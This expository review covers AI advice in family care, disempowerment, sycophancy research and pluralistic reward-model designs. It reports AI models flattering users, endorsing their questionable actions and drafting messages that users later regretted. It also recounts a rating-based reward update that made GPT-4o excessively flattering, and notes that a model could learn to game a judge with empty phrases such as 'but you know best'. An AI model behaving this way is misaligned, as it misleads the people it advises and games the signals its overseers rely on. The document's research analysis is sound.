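Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of harm in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week of December 2025. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Because the researchers could not follow users' lives, they mainly measured whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to disempowerment. A Claude model rated this potential as none, mild, moderate or severe.

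Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, which concerned distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Anthropic's summary of the study gives rates of about 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. But moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health and wellness, and less than 1% of those about software development.

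Claude most often put users' beliefs at risk by agreeing with what they already thought. It typically put their value judgements at risk by judging the character of people in their lives, and their actions most often by writing a complete script, usually for a personal relationship. A message to the daughter's brother would be one such script.

The 8% reflects ratings of the potential for distorting values, not the share of people who came to harm. Under the researchers' scheme, a conversation can count as having moderate potential if the user keeps asking "what should I do" about significant decisions. It has no potential if the model helps users clarify their own values and offers several perspectives, which nearly describes Answer C. The scale therefore rates a plain recommendation as riskier than C by design, even for a daughter with good reasons to want one. The ratings are also imprecise.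 More than 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. They found users who seemed to have adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and users who had acted against their own values in 0.018%. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent romantic interests, relatives or former partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many regretted it immediately and made comments such as "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets a message has little reason to tell the chatbot.

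### How users rated these conversations

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 Claude conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average, whether the potential concerned beliefs, values or actions. The share fell well below average when users showed signs of having adopted Claude's value judgements or carried out its scripts against their own values, but stayed above average when they appeared to have adopted false beliefs.

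Sharma and colleagues compared different conversations, not the same person's ratings at two points in time, so their results do not show that people like such advice until they act on it. They also identified many of the acted-on cases from expressions of regret, so low ratings in those cases were to be expected. People who choose to rate a conversation may not be typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a less obliging reply.

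The result for false beliefs is harder to explain away. It is also a problem for developers who hope to fix short-horizon signals by collecting ratings later, because people who never discover that a model has misled them will keep rating it highly.

### What a reward model did with similar replies

Thumbs-up ratings don't train a model directly, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations that might elicit a disempowering reply, and kept the 360 that did so most reliably. For each one, they sampled 32 replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and another model judged whether each supported disempowerment. If a user asked for a moral verdict, for example, a direct answer counted as disempowering, but asking about the user's own values did not.

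They then used the reward model to pick the best of two replies, then the best of four, and so on. This imitates training with less compute, since picking from a larger set selects more strongly for high scores. The share of disempowering replies among the winners did not change substantially as the sets grew, though it should have risen if the reward model favoured such replies and fallen if it penalised them.

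This reward model therefore did not show the strong preference for such replies that users' ratings suggest. But it didn't correct for that preference either, even though its developers had trained it for honesty and harmlessness. The test was limited by its artificial prompts and by a judge that sometimes classified near-identical replies differently. The replies also came from a model that had already finished training, so the test cannot show how much earlier reward models had shaped them.

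### Why people rate agreement highly

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them excessively. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a broad form of it, in which the model affirms users' actions or how they see themselves. They gave 11 models requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour, and the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The tests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these writers to be at fault, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

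These figures come from models such as GPT-4o, which are now old. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next. The experiments on people should stay relevant for longer. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that Cheng and colleagues had set up to either affirm or criticise their actions.

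After an affirming reply, participants felt more strongly that they were in the right, by 43% and 62% in the imagined conflicts and 25% in the live conversations. They were also less willing to apologise or put things right, by 21% and 28% in the imagined conflicts and 10% in the live conversations. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an affirming one. Yet participants rated the affirming replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the model more after reading them, and were about 13% more likely to say they would return to it.

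The affirming replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. In a family conflict, the people a flattering reply leaves out will live with its effects. A rater who judged the reply only as the daughter's adviser would have no particular reason to notice that it left out her brother.

Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so we can't tell how much of the gap in ratings comes from enjoying praise and how much from disliking criticism. They found that people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. In the live conversations, nobody established who had been in the right, and some participants may have had good reason not to apologise. The experiments also measured intentions straight after the reply, not what happened to the relationship later. Denton and colleagues cite research by Ibrahim and others on a longer-term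 effect, in which sycophantic AI makes dealing with people feel more effortful and less satisfying.

This evidence is about agreement, which is only one part of convenience. A reply can be quick and easy without flattering anyone, and Cheng and colleagues did not test whether people prefer a reply that gives them a ready-made message to one that asks them a hard question.

### Do people act on the advice?

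A bias towards pleasing advice matters because people often follow the advice they get. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, asked 2,302 people in the United Kingdom to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships and received advice, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the advised participants said they had followed the advice, and 59.5% of the control group said they had followed suggestions from their chat.

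People followed advice about health most often (73.0%) and about careers least often (64.8%). Even among those with the most serious problems, 62% reported following the advice. Giving the model personal information about the participant raised the overall rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. All these figures are self-reported.

Anderson and colleagues cite this trial as evidence that current models do not serve people well in personal matters, but it supports that claim only modestly. The advised participants' well-being dipped briefly relative to the control group's, and the groups did not differ at follow-up. If the advice had been pleasant at first but harmful later, we would expect well-being to rise and then decline. The dip may have occurred just because talking about a problem is less enjoyable than talking about a hobby. The trial also involved only one short conversation, and a filter replaced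 potentially harmful replies, so it provides little evidence about the effects of months of bad advice.

People don't follow advice indiscriminately, either. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment in which Landes and colleagues varied how well an AI system justified its moral advice. Few people adopted the advice when the justifications were bad. This gives some protection against careless answers but less against fluent ones, and the message to the brother would probably come with a good reason.

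### From ratings to trained behaviour

The step from people's ratings to models' behaviour has the least direct evidence. Cheng and colleagues write that optimising for immediate satisfaction has probably already made models more appeasing, but they did not test this possible mechanism. None of these studies compared two models that differed only in whether their raters knew the consequences of the advice.

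The closest thing to direct evidence comes from OpenAI. In April 2025, the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of releasing it because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI reported that May that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In small trials before the release, users had seemed to like the new model, while some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

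Anderson and colleagues take the episode as a sign that such failures are not rare. OpenAI did partly blame the signal that the theory predicts would cause trouble, but it had made several changes in the same update and was diagnosing its own mistake. OpenAI also said that its usual reward signal had been restraining flattery, so training on rewards does not automatically produce sycophancy. The result depends largely on which judgements go into the reward and how much weight each has.

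### Catering and caring

If ratings favour what people want at the moment, we need some idea of what a better adviser would aim for. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, approaches this by asking what relationship each training method implies. When programmers write a reward by hand, the machine resembles a subordinate who works for incentives, and when it infers a person's goals by watching them, it resembles an apprentice. With RLHF, it gives the answer that a focus group would approve of most.

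Christian thinks adopting another person's goals is an important part of care, but isn't enough. A system that inferred a compulsive gambler's goals from their behaviour would help them gamble. Care also means accepting people as they are and strengthening their ability to look after themselves and one another. Christian's example of failure is the Machine in E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), which meets every bodily need of people living alone in small rooms. It responds to each request, and the people lose the ability to support each other.

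Sometimes, then, a carer should refuse a request. Christian lists four possible grounds for doing so, which we can apply to the message for the brother:

- The carer, or society, has goals of its own. A model might decline to announce a move that the mother has not agreed to.
- The person's future self would object. The daughter may later wish she had called her brother first.
- The person has conflicting goals, and some matter more. She wants the evening to be over, but she also wants her family to stay on speaking terms.
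- Some things are good for people whatever they want. Someone might hold that honest conversation between siblings is one of them.

These grounds need different kinds of evidence. The daughter could eventually confirm or reject what the model assumed about her future self, but the last requires someone to decide what is good for her. Christian's clearest examples of refusal come from parenting, such as a carer stopping a child from pushing metal into a socket. The daughter is an adult who knows her family far better than the model does, so the comparison supports a much weaker right to refuse her.

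*Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) builds on Christian's essay and contrasts catering with caring. A system that caters gives people what they ask for and optimises for the preferences they reveal. Rousse wants systems that support people's own capacity to care, which he describes as a set of skills that need practice. These skills include noticing what matters, putting it into words, committing to something without guarantees, and coordinating with others through requests and promises.

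On this view, the main trouble with the ready-made message is that the daughter did not write it. She may start with a vague sense that something is wrong and discover what she thinks only by trying to explain it to her brother. Rousse argues that when AI drafts our communications, it removes the process by which an unformed concern becomes a real commitment.

The people who disowned the messages they had sent give this some support, but Rousse's general claim is too strong. A draft can also help someone work out what they think, because it is often easier to see what is wrong with someone else's sentence than to write your own. Rousse also does not measure whether people who use drafts become worse at putting their concerns into words. A more defensible claim is that a draft does harm when it replaces thinking the user still needed to do.

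### The case for convenience

Someone who looks after a parent with dementia usually needs convenience. An hour saved on a message gives the carer time to sleep, or to be with the parent without dealing with logistics. Carers also need energy to act on their values, and they can't protect a parent's dignity if they collapse. Treating speed and ease as temptations that pull people away from their real values overlooks this.

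The invented scores were for a daughter who had not yet made up her mind. Suppose instead she has talked it through with her mother, her brother knows the decision is coming, and she can't face writing another message. The message might then score 0.9 now and 0.8 later, while Answer C, which reopens a settled question, might score 0.5 now and 0.4 later. The message scores higher whatever weight a rater gives to the future, so a developer who trained the model to distrust convenience would serve this daughter badly.

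Withholding help can also be disrespectful. An adult who asks a model to write a message and gets a question about her values instead may reasonably feel treated like a child or a patient. Sharma and colleagues say that deferring to someone is not inherently a problem, and that losing a skill need not disempower anyone. Few people, for example, are worse off for navigating by GPS instead of by the stars. They also warn that immediate safety should come first for people in acute crisis, and that focusing on empowerment could do harm if it delayed help. About 1 in 300 of the conversations they studied showed signs of severe vulnerability, and one group of these users had caring responsibilities as well as troubles such as illness, bereavement or debt.

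Long-term advice often takes effort to follow, too. The University of Bath's *Why mental health advice often adds to your to-do list* (2025) summarises research which found that both people and chatbots are far more likely to suggest doing something extra than cutting something out, which may leave people more overwhelmed. The research was about mental health advice in general, not carers, but it fits the daughter's case because Answer C gives her another conversation to arrange. A reply that told her which tasks she could drop this week might help her more, and would also be convenient.

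Quick advice from a model may also be better than the alternatives. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) reports two studies, with 210 participants in total, in which experts compared models' advice with the most popular advice on Reddit. The experts ranked the models' advice higher overall and for effectiveness and warmth, though they judged only the text, before anyone had followed the advice. But someone writing at midnight often has only a chatbot or a forum to turn to. As Christian notes, human carers are in short supply, and in 2018 the Japanese government predicted a shortfall of 370,000 by 2025.

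This defence justifies giving convenience substantial weight in the reward, but it doesn't justify giving nearly zero weight to everything that happens afterwards, as a developer does by relying on first impressions alone. An exhausted carer has more reason than most to want advice that won't cause a family quarrel next month. Both papers that criticise short-horizon training accept part of the defence. Denton and colleagues say the goal should not be to eliminate short-term usefulness, and Anderson and colleagues would keep immediate preference as the target for tasks such as coding and summarising.

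The model could also write the message and add one line asking whether the daughter's mother has heard the news yet, which makes the choice less stark than the example suggested. Suppose this reply scores 0.85 now, because the question is a slight nuisance, and 0.7 later. It beats the bare message whenever later effects have a weight above 0.1, and beats Answer C at any weight below 1.5. A modest weight on later effects would therefore be enough to favour this reply, though the bare message still wins if they have no weight.

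Such a line can become an empty formula, however. When Sharma and colleagues reviewed their AI judge's decisions, they found that it had classified replies with identical advice differently only because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". A model trained on those decisions could learn to add the phrase without changing the advice. It could also learn to ask every daughter whether her mother knows, even one who has already settled the matter with her mother.

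## Reward models that keep several judgements apart

When we added the two scores for the message to the brother, one for tonight and one for six months later, the total no longer showed that one was very good and the other poor. Similarly, a single score for Answer A (the move into residential care) doesn't show that 60% of raters put it first and 40% put it last. Researchers have tried four main ways to keep this information. They give each answer a spread of scores, train several reward functions side by side, learn a separate reward for each person, or score each value separately. All four still need a rule for choosing an answer.

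### A bell curve for each answer

A distributional reward model takes the same input as an ordinary one, a prompt and an answer, but outputs a spread of scores. The simplest version assumes that the scores form a bell curve, so it outputs just two numbers, a mean r and a standard deviation s. To predict a comparison, it imagines drawing one score from each answer's curve and works out how often the first is higher:

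P(1 preferred to 2) = Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like σ, and the square root is the two answers' combined spread. Training minimises the average −log P of the raters' choices, as in the Bradley–Terry method.

Ideally, an answer that divides people would get a wide curve, and an answer that everybody finds acceptable would get a narrow one. But comparisons alone cannot establish their widths. If 60% of raters prefer A to C, the fraction inside Φ must be 0.253. A gap of 0.253 between the means with a combined spread of 1 fits the votes exactly, and so does a gap of 2.53 with a combined spread of 10. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that multiplying every mean and every spread by the same positive number leaves all the predicted votes unchanged. The Bradley–Terry rule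 avoids this problem by fixing the amount of noise in advance, but then it can express disagreement only as a small gap between scores.

### Anchors for the scale

Fang and colleagues fix the scale by adding labels for single answers. Each label records whether an answer reaches a lower threshold and whether it reaches a higher one. Suppose we call the thresholds "acceptable" and "good" and place them at 0 and 1. If a share q₁ of raters find an answer acceptable and a share q₂ find it good, then

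s = 1 / (z₁ − z₂) and r = s × z₁

where z₁ and z₂ are the points at which Φ equals q₁ and q₂. Say half the raters call A good and half call C good, but 84% find C acceptable and only 69% find A acceptable. For C, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so its mean and its spread are both 1. For A, z₁ is 0.5 and z₂ is 0, so its mean is also 1 but its spread is 2. A direct comparison of A and C would have shown an even split and nothing more.

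In training, the developer adds a second loss that is small when the model gives a high probability to the category each answer received (below both thresholds, between them or above both). With MultiPref, the dataset with four raters per pair, this helped on RewardBench, a standard test, but not on PPE-P. A small reward model with anchors from a DeepSeek model picked the better answer in 80.4% of RewardBench pairs, against 73.2% for the bell-curve model without anchors and 71.7% for a Bradley–Terry model. On PPE-P, it scored 58.2% and the Bradley–Terry model 59.3%.

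The anchors in these experiments came from AI judges or another reward model, not from people. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the information about quality that the stronger judge supplied. A single score for each answer also doesn't show how people would disagree about it. Asking people directly would be better, and the Malaysian participants who marked answers as acceptable or not already supplied one of the two labels. The method may not need many human labels, since accuracy fell little when Fang and colleagues used only half of the anchor data.

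Even with good anchors, a bell curve has only one peak. In the running example, A brings a benefit of 1.0 to one camp and nothing to the other, but the curve would peak at about 0.6, a benefit that neither camp gets. The formula also treats the two draws as independent, as though different people had judged the two answers. Suppose C has almost no spread, A and B have equal spreads, and the model correctly predicts that 60% prefer A to C and 60% prefer C to B. It then predicts that 64% prefer A to B. The true figure is 60%, because the people who like A are the same people who dislike B, and the model cannot represent that.

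### Categories and diffusion

A categorical reward model outputs a probability for each of several fixed grades, such as 0 to 4, instead of a bell curve. Developers can train it to give high probability to the grades that raters chose, so it can put 60% on the top grade for A and 40% on the bottom one. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) object that such a model can't make distinctions finer than its grades. They also criticise models that predict a fixed list of percentiles, because the estimates can contradict one another, for example by placing the 30th percentile above the 40th.

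Wang and colleagues instead use diffusion, a technique best known from image generators. A frozen language model first turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers. A real rating is mixed with random noise, and a small network learns to predict the noise using a squared-error loss. To score a new answer, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps, which produces one possible rating. Repeating this 32 times gives a spread of ratings, which can have any number of peaks. When the training data contain only comparisons, they invent scores one point apart for the chosen and rejected answers and add a Bradley–Terry loss, so the spread depends partly on scores that no rater gave.

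Wang and colleagues tested the version trained on ratings against HelpSteer2's individual ratings, which run from 0 to 4. For helpfulness, 43% of answers had received ratings at least two points apart. The team measured how far, on average, the predicted ratings would have to move to match the real ones. For helpfulness, this distance was 0.80 points for the diffusion model and 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the same overall mix of ratings for every answer. The model also did better on two other measures of distance. For correctness, it did better than the baseline on the first measure (0.85 against 1.02) but slightly worse on the other two.

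The model also predicted separate peaks more often when raters disagreed. It did so for 38% of answers whose helpfulness ratings differed by at most one point, 56% of those whose ratings differed by two or more, and 63% of those with both high and low ratings. But a second peak is only a weak sign of disagreement. We calculate from these figures that about 53% of answers with several predicted peaks had ratings at least two points apart, compared with 43% of all answers. Each answer had only three to five raters, so some real disagreements will also have gone unrecorded.

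### Several reward functions with weights

A spread for each answer shows that some people dislike A, but not which answer they would like instead. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, keep whole points of view by training several reward functions, each of which scores every answer. Each function j has a weight αⱼ, and the weights add up to 1. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every prompt and every pair of answers,

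total weight of the functions that score answer 1 higher = share of raters who prefer answer 1

In the running example, two functions are enough. The first ranks the answers A, C, B and has a weight of 0.6, and the second ranks them B, C, A and has a weight of 0.4. Together they give A 60% against both C and B, and C 60% against B, exactly matching the votes.

Real sets satisfy the equation only approximately, so Halpern and colleagues measure the average squared difference between its two sides. Their main theorem is that a set of roughly 1/ε functions can bring this error down to ε, however many raters there are. The reasoning is similar to that behind an opinion poll. If we pick k people at random and use their rankings as the functions, the expected squared error for any pair is at most 1/(4k), so at least one choice of k people must have an average error no higher than that. Twenty-five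 functions are therefore enough for an error of 0.01, or a typical miss of 10 percentage points. But unless P equals NP, no efficient method can always find a perfectly calibrated set, even with one prompt and exact vote shares.

The team builds the set one function at a time. The first function learns to match the vote shares, each later one learns from the remaining errors, and the team readjusts the weights after each addition. On four datasets (MultiPref, HelpSteer2, a set of rated summaries and a set with simulated raters), two to four functions together had a lower error than any single function could achieve. Gains tapered off at about six functions.

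However, that comparison uses a weak baseline, a single function that always predicts the majority's choice with certainty. Such a function has a squared error of 0.16 on each pair in the running example. The ordinary reward model predicted 57% and 63% where the truth was 60%, a squared error of only about 0.001. The better argument for a set is that a developer could keep one policy for each point of view. Training a policy on one score with a small β nearly eliminated B, whereas a policy trained on the second function alone would favour it.

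Halpern and colleagues also prove that dropping functions that disagree unusually often with the raters worsens calibration by only a limited amount. This could remove a function that favours the supplement. But because it selects functions by how widely raters agree with them, it could also remove a small group's defensible view about a mother's independence.

### The same votes from different people

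Votes on pairs do not record who cast them, and very different populations can produce the same votes. The table compares the original population with an invented one. As before, a first choice has a benefit of 1.0, a second choice 0.9 and a last choice 0.

| | Original population | Invented population |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings | 60% A, C, B; 40% B, C, A | 20% A, C, B; 40% A, B, C; 40% C, B, A |
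| A against C | 60% | 60% |
| A against B | 60% | 60% |
| C against B | 60% | 60% |
| Average benefit of A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average benefit of C | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Average benefit of B | 0.40 | 0.72 |

In the original population, C is the compromise that nobody minds, but in the other, 40% of people like it least, and B (staying at home with paid help) would serve families best on average. A set calibrated to the first population is also perfectly calibrated to the second. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can recover the true groups from pairwise votes alone. A developer can tell the two populations apart only by knowing which votes came from the same person, or by asking people to rank three or more answers at once.

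### Learning one person's reward

Personalised reward models use this record of who chose what. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, give the reward model an extra input, z, a short list of numbers that stands for whatever makes one person's choices differ from another's. Nobody tells the model what z is. A second network, the encoder, reads a few of the person's earlier choices and outputs a bell curve of plausible values for z. Training then minimises

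−log σ(r(chosen, z) − r(rejected, z)) + a penalty on the encoder

The penalty grows as the encoder's curve moves away from a standard bell curve, which makes the encoder less likely to memorise individuals. Poddar and colleagues imagine a new user of a deployed chatbot answering two to eight survey questions.

The team tested the method on language, using simulated people. In one dataset, one person always chose the more helpful answer and the other the more honest one. The team kept only the pairs on which the two disagreed, so a shared reward model could do no better than chance. It scored 49.8%, a distributional model scored 49.6%, and the personalised model scored 74.8%. With four simulated people, the personalised model had a smaller lead, scoring 61.5% to the shared model's 53.5%. These results show that the method can find a clear difference between people, but they don't show whether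 real people differ so clearly.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the model can learn to ignore z. Because the text of an answer already allows fairly good predictions, training may settle on a single shared reward, and minority preferences disappear again. They detected this by reversing all of a person's choices and checking whether the encoder's output changed. If it stays the same, z carries no information about taste. They added a loss that pushes the encoder to give opposite values for the original and reversed choices. In their experiments this reduced the problem and improved predictions.

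A simpler design learns a small number of reward functions that everybody shares and gives each person a set of weights on them:

reward for person u = w₁ × f₁(prompt, answer) + w₂ × f₂(prompt, answer) + …

Developers fit the functions and weights jointly, using the Bradley–Terry loss. *LoRe* (2025) explains that a new person requires learning only the weights, so a few examples should be enough. If one function happened to track safety and another the mother's wishes, two daughters could share both functions and differ only in their weights. But training does not guarantee such meanings, because many different sets of functions, each with matching weights, make exactly the same predictions.

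### Does personalisation work with real people?

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on simulated people with very diverse tastes and on PRISM, where participants had fewer than six conversations each on average. The paper's own method also uses shared functions, but represents each person by a bell curve that narrows as that person makes more choices. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted which answer a person preferred.

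| Reward model | Simulated people | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 90.4% | 60.1% |
| Variational preference learning | 86.6% | 59.2% |
| LoRe | 89.0% | 60.0% |
| Lee and colleagues' method | 95.3% | 61.8% |

On PRISM, two of the three personalised methods did slightly worse than a model that ignored who was asking, and the best one gained less than two percentage points.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, looked more directly for an individual signal. They split each person's weights into a shared part and a personal part, fitted both, and then deleted the personal part. On Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries, this changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, even though the 200 people they used had a median of 225 comparisons each. On PRISM, a reward fitted to one person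 predicted that person's choices no better than a reward fitted to somebody else. For newcomers with five comparisons, adding a personal part lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

The method could find differences that the team had planted. For simulated people with conflicting tastes, the reward fitted to a person beat one fitted to someone else by 40 points. When the team inserted an artificial split into PRISM's data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. But the planted differences were strong and simple, and real ones may be weaker or more complex. All the fitted rewards also relied on text representations from a model already trained to give one score, which may have lost some of what people disagree about. Eldagla and colleagues therefore claim only that their method finds no reliable benefit with these data.

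They also corrected an error in LoRe's published code, which had stored chosen answers as plain text but rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore identify the rejected answer by its punctuation. Fixing the error lowered accuracy from about 98% to 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model LoRe was meant to improve on.

Average accuracy can also hide what happens to minorities. In the running example, a single reward function that follows the majority predicts 60% of choices correctly: all of the majority's and none of the minority's. Personal rewards could predict everyone's choices correctly. If predictions for 5% of people went from always wrong to always right, the average would rise by five points, which Eldagla and colleagues would have noticed. They could have missed the same change for 0.1% of people, because the average would rise by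 only 0.1 points.

Personalisation has a further problem in care that better data will not fix. The model learns from the choices of the person typing, so even a reward fitted perfectly to the daughter would reflect her mother's wishes only as far as the daughter takes them into account.

### Rewards written in words

All the methods so far infer people's values from clicks, but two raters who both value dignity can choose opposite answers. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, ask people for their reasons instead. A participant names a value, looks at examples of behaviour and explains what is right or wrong with each. A language model then lists possible features the person is using and suggests others, and the person responds. The last question is about the example that is hardest for the model to classify. The transcript becomes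 the input to a second language model, which judges new cases. This method has no training loss because the model's parameters never change.

In the first study, 21 participants judged whether a character in a simple apple-picking game behaved respectfully. The reward model matched their later judgements 68% of the time (with both verdicts weighted equally), against 59% for a version without the reflective questions. A small neural network trained on 30 of a person's own judgements also reached 59%, and one trained on everybody's reached 48%. In the second study, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do when someone would be harmed either way. The reflective questions raised accuracy from 53% to 65%, but ordinary neural networks did better, reaching 79% when trained on one person's judgements and 77% when trained on everybody's. People agreed more in the second study, so pooling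 their data reduced accuracy only slightly.

The conversations took 16 and 18 minutes on average, which is a long time for a carer to spend at midnight. They may also change the participants' values while recording them. Several participants revised their idea of respect after the model suggested features they hadn't considered. This could be the reflection that Blair and colleagues hoped for, or the model's influence. Participants gave the judgements used for testing after the conversation, so the reward model may have predicted them better partly because it had helped to shape them.

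### One score for each value

A vector reward is a list of scores, one for each value or quality. The physicians' profiles had the same structure. The bare message to the brother and Answer C would each have one score for tonight and one for later. A developer who decided to give the score for later more weight could do so without collecting new judgements.

Wang and colleagues trained their main diffusion model to output a vector of scores for 19 attributes, including helpfulness and coherence. Each of the 569,000 training examples has ratings for only some attributes, so the loss counts errors only on those. Because the model produces a distribution of vectors, it could in principle represent raters who agree that an answer is safe but disagree about whether it is kind. For the benchmark tests, however, Wang and colleagues averaged the scores into one number, as developers usually do with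 rubrics.

A vector of scores covers only the values that somebody chose to rate. If nobody rates how answers affect the bond between mother and daughter, no choice of weights can account for it. Separate scores may also partly measure the same thing. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) asked language models to rate the grammar of sentences that described good or terrible acts. On a scale from −10 to 10, one small model, Qwen2.5 7B, gave 9.29 to a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water and −3.77 to an equally grammatical one about abandoning children at a rest stop. Morality and grammar were almost unrelated in people's ratings (a correlation of 0.05), but in this model's ratings the correlation was 0.46.

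Most of the open models that Cho and colleagues tested had this problem with grammar, and the closed ones did not. But some closed models also let the morality of a scene affect their estimates of what a background object, such as a watch, was worth. The experiment tested language models, not reward models, though developers usually build reward models from language models. In care, a reward model might give an answer a low safety score because it rates poorly how the answer treats the mother's wishes. The vector would then appear to contain two separate judgements when the model had made only one.

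### When people disagree and when the model does not know

A prediction that 60% of people prefer A to C can mean that there is good evidence of a 60/40 split, or that there is little evidence either way. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. More ratings reduce only the second, because the first comes from real disagreement among raters rather than from model error. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) treats the two kinds as separate levels, one for how the pool of raters divides and one for how uncertain the model's estimate of that division is.

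One way to distinguish disagreement among people from uncertainty in the model is to train the same model several times from different starting points. If five copies all predict that 60% of people will prefer an answer, this suggests that people are divided. If the copies predict 95%, 20%, 90%, 25% and 70%, the average is still 60%, but the spread shows that the model is uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses the spread between copies to measure the model's uncertainty and the spread of repeated human ratings to measure disagreement. Similar predictions don't prove that the model is right, since the copies can share the same error.

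*RewardUQ* (2026) notes that a standard reward model treats all disagreement as noise in the labels, so it cannot record the distinction. A bell-curve model can represent disagreement as spread, but the spread can also widen when the model is unsure. When Wang and colleagues set aside the 30% of mathematics problems with the most uncertain choices, their diffusion model's accuracy on the rest rose from 51% to 57%. Mathematics problems have right answers, so the spread there must have reflected ignorance rather than a difference in values. Lee and colleagues' method mixes the two for individual people. It gave one PRISM participant a wide curve because they had made only three choices, and another a fairly wide one because their ten choices covered five styles.

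A pairwise calibrated set represents disagreement between raters directly, but it has no separate measure of ignorance. Its functions differ because the raters disagreed, unlike the five copies, which are all trained on the same target. A developer who wanted to measure both disagreement and ignorance would have to train the whole set several times.

| Design | Data needed from each person | Accuracy for minorities | Disagreement or ignorance? | Tested on |
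|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of scores | None, though repeated ratings of each answer help | Can show that some people object, but not who | Tends to mix the two | General chat, safety, mathematics and code |
| Weighted set of functions | None, but several votes per pair | Can include their view, but cannot tell who holds it | Shows disagreement only | General chat, summaries and simulated raters |
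| Personal reward | A few choices, or a conversation of about 16 minutes | Good for simulated people, little or no average gain on PRISM | Can estimate uncertainty about a person, but may mix in varied taste | Simulated people, general chat, a game and driving dilemmas |
| Vector of values | None for the scores, some for personal weights | Depends on whether their values are on the list | Neither, unless each score also has a spread | General chat, safety, mathematics and code |

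None of these experiments tested a reward model on care tasks. PRISM comes closest among the chat datasets, because it includes conversations about values and controversial subjects, and personalisation helped least there. The physicians' dilemmas involved care, but Chandak and colleagues used each doctor's weights to describe decisions, not to train a model. Each doctor's profile also required 50 choices between treatments, far more than a chatbot could ask the daughter to make before answering her question.

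## Deciding which answers count and how to act on them

In the running example, 60% of raters value Answer A (moving) at 1.0, Answer C (the trade-off) at 0.9 and Answer B (staying at home) at 0, and the other 40% reverse the values of A and B. Even a reward model that learned all this and kept the scores separate would still have to give the daughter one answer. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, separates the question of what a model should do with disagreement from the question of whose preferences define success, which researchers often mix up.

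### Presenting, adapting or matching

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three ways a model could handle disagreement. An Overton pluralistic model, named after the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time (the Overton window), presents all the reasonable answers. A steerable model adapts to a specified perspective, such as a value or a school of thought. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

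An Overton reply to the daughter would make the case for moving, for staying, and probably for a trial stay. Answer C is a short version of this. An Overton reply suits someone who has just begun to consider the question, but it would give a carer who has weighed the options for weeks more to read when she needs help. Sorensen and colleagues also warn of false balance, where a model presents a weak position as equal to a strong one.

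A long list of views can also look better than it is, so Wu and Bodhwani measure both coverage, the share of people's defensible views that a reply includes, and validity, the share of the reply's views that are defensible. If moving and staying were the only defensible views, a reply that offered both plus an ineffective supplement would have 100% coverage but only 67% validity.

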